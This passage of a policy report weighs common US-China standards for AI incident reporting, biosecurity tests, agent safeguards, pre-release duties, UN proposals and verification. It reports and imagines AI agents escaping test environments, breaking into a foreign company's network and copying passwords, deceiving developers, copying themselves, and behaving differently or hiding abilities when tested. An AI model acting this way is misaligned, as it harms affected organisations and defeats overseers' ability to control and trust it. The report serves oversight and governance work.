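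An event can rank at the top of one incident-reporting system and not count at all in another. TC260 grades incidents by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the social harm. Its highest level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, but loss of control does not appear in its guidelines. California's rules cover loss of control but not misinformation. If Washington accepted TC260's categories unchanged, it might commit itself to reporting political speech.

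A narrower definition would avoid this. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which China and the United States both joined in the 1980s, covers accidents whose radiation could affect another country, so a government doesn't have to report every fault in a reactor. An AI version could cover any system that enters a foreign computer without permission, or that could reach other countries and keeps running after its operator tries to stop it. Speakers at the Brookings event similarly called for communication about incidents "crossing borders or potentially crossing borders".

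Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussing cases that are already public. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists such cases from this year, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests or training. Officials from each country could mark the cases they would have wanted to hear about, then compare lists. Any differences would show what the definition still had to settle.

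Common standards could also adopt the EU Code's principle that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies would then have less reason to spend the first few days after an incident consulting lawyers.

### One invented escape, followed through the rules

Suppose that in March 2027 an American developer is testing an unreleased model. An agent gets out through a badly configured connection, enters the network of a shipping company in the Chinese port city of Ningbo, and copies some passwords. Nobody is hurt and the port keeps working. The developer notices and shuts the agent down.

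California may not require a report, because its law covers loss of control only when someone dies or is injured. The developer might have to report the agent for deceiving it, but not if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke deception. If the law applies, the developer has 15 days to tell the state. New York's text is almost identical, so it is also unclear whether New York would require a report, but if it did, the deadline would be Thursday.

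Under the EU Code, the developer would probably have until Saturday to report the break-in, because it looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. But lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules cover an unreleased model, and the report would go only to the EU, not to China.

TC260's guidelines are for companies that provide AI services, so they would probably not apply to an American developer with no service in China. The shipping company might have to report the break-in itself, because China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators no more than four hours to report a serious incident. But the company would have to notice the break-in first, and it may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose agent it was.

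Beijing could therefore hear about an attack within hours but wait weeks for an explanation, or never get one. None of the four rules requires anyone to inform a foreign government. California could pass a report to federal officials, who could then use the incident channel. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly what should happen after an alert. Beijing might first get an explanation from the developer's announcement.

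The example is plausible, since the OpenAI model that got into the Australian health data portal in June 2026 also did so during an internal training and evaluation exercise.

If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a shipping company in Seattle, the incident would fit poorly under TC260's guidelines. These call for companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, but the types they list mostly concern harmful content or damage to the developer's own data and models. Even if the developer did report the break-in, Chinese officials could decide not to tell Washington.

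Two reporting duties would close most of this gap. A developer would tell its own government within 72 hours of discovering that its AI had entered a foreign system, and that government would pass the basic facts to the affected country's government within another day. The affected government mainly needs to know which systems the AI entered, when it did so and whether it has stopped. The report needn't explain how the model works.

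### Tests for biological misuse

Chinese and Western researchers already use some of the same tests. Shanghai AI Lab's framework sets a red line for models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. To look for such models, it prescribes two sets of questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, both from American-led research teams.

China has the tests but does not require developers to use them. TC260 came close to writing such a rule in February 2024, when it told companies in an earlier version of its generative AI requirements to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. The 31 risks in the 2025 standard do not include those dangers.

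Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators could make companies run Shanghai AI Lab's tests on every new frontier model and report the results. This would be a big change, because only three of the 13 Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey they cite had published the results of risk evaluations.

The questions are the most sensitive part of such a test. A good question about making a pathogen can itself be a hazard, and a company that obtained the questions could train its model to pass. The two sides could agree on the topics, the scoring and the pass mark while keeping separate sets of questions. Each could then test the same open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and Beam. If the two sets ranked the models differently, the testers could work out why without showing each other the questions.

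Few governments would openly object to such tests, although security officials might not want foreigners to learn which pathogens worry them most. Developers whose models rarely refuse requests would have more reason to object. A common pass mark would still be only a rough guide to how much uplift a model provides in practice.

### Minimum safeguards for agents

China has more specific rules on agents than the West does, and it recently had to use them quickly. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warned that the agent could misinterpret instructions and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut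 down any that behaved abnormally.

China is drafting a mandatory standard that could turn such advice into requirements. Western laws cover agents mainly through general duties on their developers. The two sides could still agree on a short list of safeguards. It could include the identities and narrow permissions in TC260's Framework, logs that the agent can't change, and a shutdown mechanism that it can't access. These are ordinary security measures, so sharing them would reveal little.

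Common standards for sandboxes are harder to agree on. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges on how to build sandboxes that can contain these models, and on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Explaining how an agent escaped would help other developers, but it could also help an attacker. Companies could treat escapes like other security flaws, fixing the fault first and publishing the details later.

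An inspector in either country could buy an agent and test whether it can be stopped. Inspectors couldn't buy prototypes, though, and many of the worst escapes of 2026 began in companies' test environments, so a standard that covered only products would miss much of the danger. If the standard also covered test environments, only domestic regulators or evaluators working inside the companies could check compliance.

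Companies that want to sell agents quickly would probably object to the cost. Foreign companies might also suspect that a mandatory Chinese standard is a trade barrier. A jointly written minimum standard would ease that worry.

### Duties before release, and China's emergency system

Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin in November 2026 that incident reporting helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the US-China dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

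Zhang and colleagues have a detailed proposal for China. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of disasters into four phases, and officials have used this system for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics. A national plan from February 2025 put AI security on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases, and TC260's guidelines already apply the four phases to AI. Zhang and colleagues would fit frontier safety frameworks into the first two phases, with other measures for the rest:

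- **Prevent.** Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance which safeguards each one requires.
- **Warn.** Developers test their models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while data centres look for signs that a model is copying itself.
- **Respond.** The company restricts or withdraws the dangerous model and reports what happened.
- **Recover.** Investigators find out what failed without looking for someone to punish, and staff rehearse for the next emergency.

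This would require little change to the existing registration process. Chinese companies would add a safety framework to the documents they already prepare before launch, and the tests would cover catastrophic risks as well as content. The framework would have to set several thresholds beyond what the current model can do. A company that had no framework, or whose model failed the new tests, could not register the model.

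There is a good case for making this compulsory, because companies have often broken their voluntary promises. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, but the three Chinese signatories and five of the other 17 have not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone.

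Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A framework works best against dangers people can foresee and measure, and it depends on good tests, sensible thresholds and honest companies. Officials may make the rules too rigid, and companies may report too little. Frameworks are also less useful in the last two phases than in the first two.

Testing a model has been compared to monitoring for earthquakes, but a model, unlike an earthquake, can behave differently because someone is measuring it. China's registration process covers only public services, so a company could still use an unregistered model inside its own laboratory. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so nearly all the useful safety work on it has to happen beforehand.

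Beijing would find it easier to agree on this common standard with Brussels than with Washington. EU law already imposes similar duties, while the Trump administration keeps its testing framework secret. European officials could recognise Chinese dangerous-capability evaluations without accepting the political tests that go with them.

### Two plans for the United Nations

On 23 September 2026, Amodei spoke by video at the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Roytburg describes Amodei's plan as starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Countries would then build ways to verify each other's commitments and finally set up a global alert system. Amodei also asked for common standards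 for testing models for misuse and loss of control, dpa-AFX reports.

A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would add little to what governments have already promised, because the Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop such weapons by any method. A new agreement would be more useful if it made governments impose duties on AI developers. The UN Security Council did something similar in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every country to outlaw the acquisition of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons by terrorists and other non-state actors. China and the United States can each veto a Council resolution, so both would have to accept a new one.

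The first American and Chinese responses overlapped a little. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator but accepted cooperation to share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. An exchange of testing methods would fit both positions, but an international body with power over companies would conflict with Kratsios's and might not fit Fu's either.

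Ten months earlier, Chinese and foreign experts had published a more ambitious plan, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work. The contributors included people from Alibaba, Tencent, CAICT and several European universities, but nobody from the leading American AI companies.

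One proposal is for a UN-centred system that would monitor frontier models, run joint tests and warn of serious risks. Specialists would discuss routine risks, and national leaders would meet about the gravest ones. In an emergency, countries could act together to suspend dangerous research, stop a model's deployment or freeze its funding. The proposal draws on the climate science panel, the peer reviews of nuclear plants and the international rules on disease outbreaks.

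It's unclear who could order an emergency halt. The group suggests a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly can't normally bind governments. International conventions could create binding duties over time, but the group notes that negotiating them takes years, while AI changes monthly or even weekly.

The plan also calls for international rules on computing power and criticises export controls. American officials would probably see that as an attempt to loosen their chip controls through the United Nations. However, AI Safety in China says the proposal could influence the CAC, which organises the conference. Some parts of the plan could work separately. For example, a severity scale for AI incidents, like the seven-level scale for nuclear events, would not require a new UN body or a deal on chips.

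Amodei proposes starting with an agreement among democracies, but Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a system that leaves out much of the world will struggle to verify compliance and gain legitimacy. A group of democracies could still check its own members, which would be a useful start. But it couldn't check Chinese laboratories, and Beijing would have little reason to trust rules it had no part in writing.

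### What verification could check today

Governments can already check a lot without each other's permission. They can read published safety frameworks to see whether they contain the promised thresholds. They can download an open-weight model and repeat its developer's tests. They can also test a closed model through its public service, though the developer might recognise the testers or change the model afterwards.

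Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the computing power at Horinger, but such images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government could therefore spot a big new site but not tell whether a company was obeying Amodei's proposed 60-day wait.

Other promises are almost impossible to check from outside. A company could hide an unreleased model, and a model could hide its abilities even from honest testers. Human control of weapons is just as hard to check, because an attack may look the same whether a person or a machine approved it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding Bessent announced in November.

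The ban on AI-made bioweapons would be easy to sign but very hard to verify. The United States rejected a draft inspection system for the existing treaty in 2001. President Trump has since promised verification by AI, in a pledge quoted by the Carnegie Endowment. AI might help inspectors search trade records or scientific papers for warning signs, but it can't get them into a laboratory if the government refuses to let them in.

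Evaluators inside the companies could see much more than outsiders. But Beijing is unlikely to accept an American official inside DeepSeek, and Washington wouldn't want a Chinese one inside Anthropic. For now, each government would probably have to check its own companies and give the other a summary. The recipient could compare it with what it knew from public models and victims of incidents. The comparison would expose careless companies and some false statements, but probably not a government determined to cheat.

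Incident reporting is the best fit for a common standard when countries have limited means of checking each other's compliance. If one country fails to report that one of its AI agents broke into a company in another, the victim may still have logs of the intrusion, whereas a broken promise about research inside a laboratory may leave no trace that outsiders can see.

### Where to negotiate

The possible venues differ in who belongs to them and what they can do.

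| Venue | Members | Mandate | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China AI Dialogue | The two governments | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with a separate channel for incidents | Every other country, and any visible role for companies |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Independent experts on the panel, all UN member states in the Dialogue | The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue discusses governance | Power to make rules, and American support for central control |
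| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members, led by China | Cooperate on development, rules and technical standards | The United States and other major Western democracies |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya | Develop and compare ways of testing models | China |
| ISO/IEC, the main international bodies for technical standards | National standards bodies, including China's and America's | Write voluntary technical standards | Power to enforce them, and speed |

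The bilateral dialogue is the best place to agree on what counts as an incident, because the two governments whose companies build most frontier models can do so without waiting for anyone else. Chan also stresses that official talks bring approval from senior leaders in Beijing, which Chinese specialists need before they can make much progress.

The network of safety institutes has the most relevant skills for comparing tests, but China is not a member. Britain or Singapore could invite Shanghai AI Lab to a joint exercise on an open-weight model without first offering China membership. Britain is well placed to do this because its institute has already tested Kimi K3. Britain also plans to make AI central to its presidency next year of the G20, which includes both China and the United States.

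The UN bodies could give poorer countries a say, and their support would make it harder to dismiss a standard as a private deal between two powers. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. His panel can assess the evidence for such claims but can't make anyone slow down. China's new organisation could spread a standard among its members, and Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu has said it could complement the UN's work.

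ISO/IEC is an attractive venue for common standards because Chinese and American experts already work there and no treaty is needed. But a new standard often takes about three years, by which time a test written for today's models would be badly out of date. Definitions and severity scales last longer. The two governments could agree on a one-page definition, apply it to real incidents for a year, and then submit the corrected version to ISO/IEC as the basis for a wider standard.
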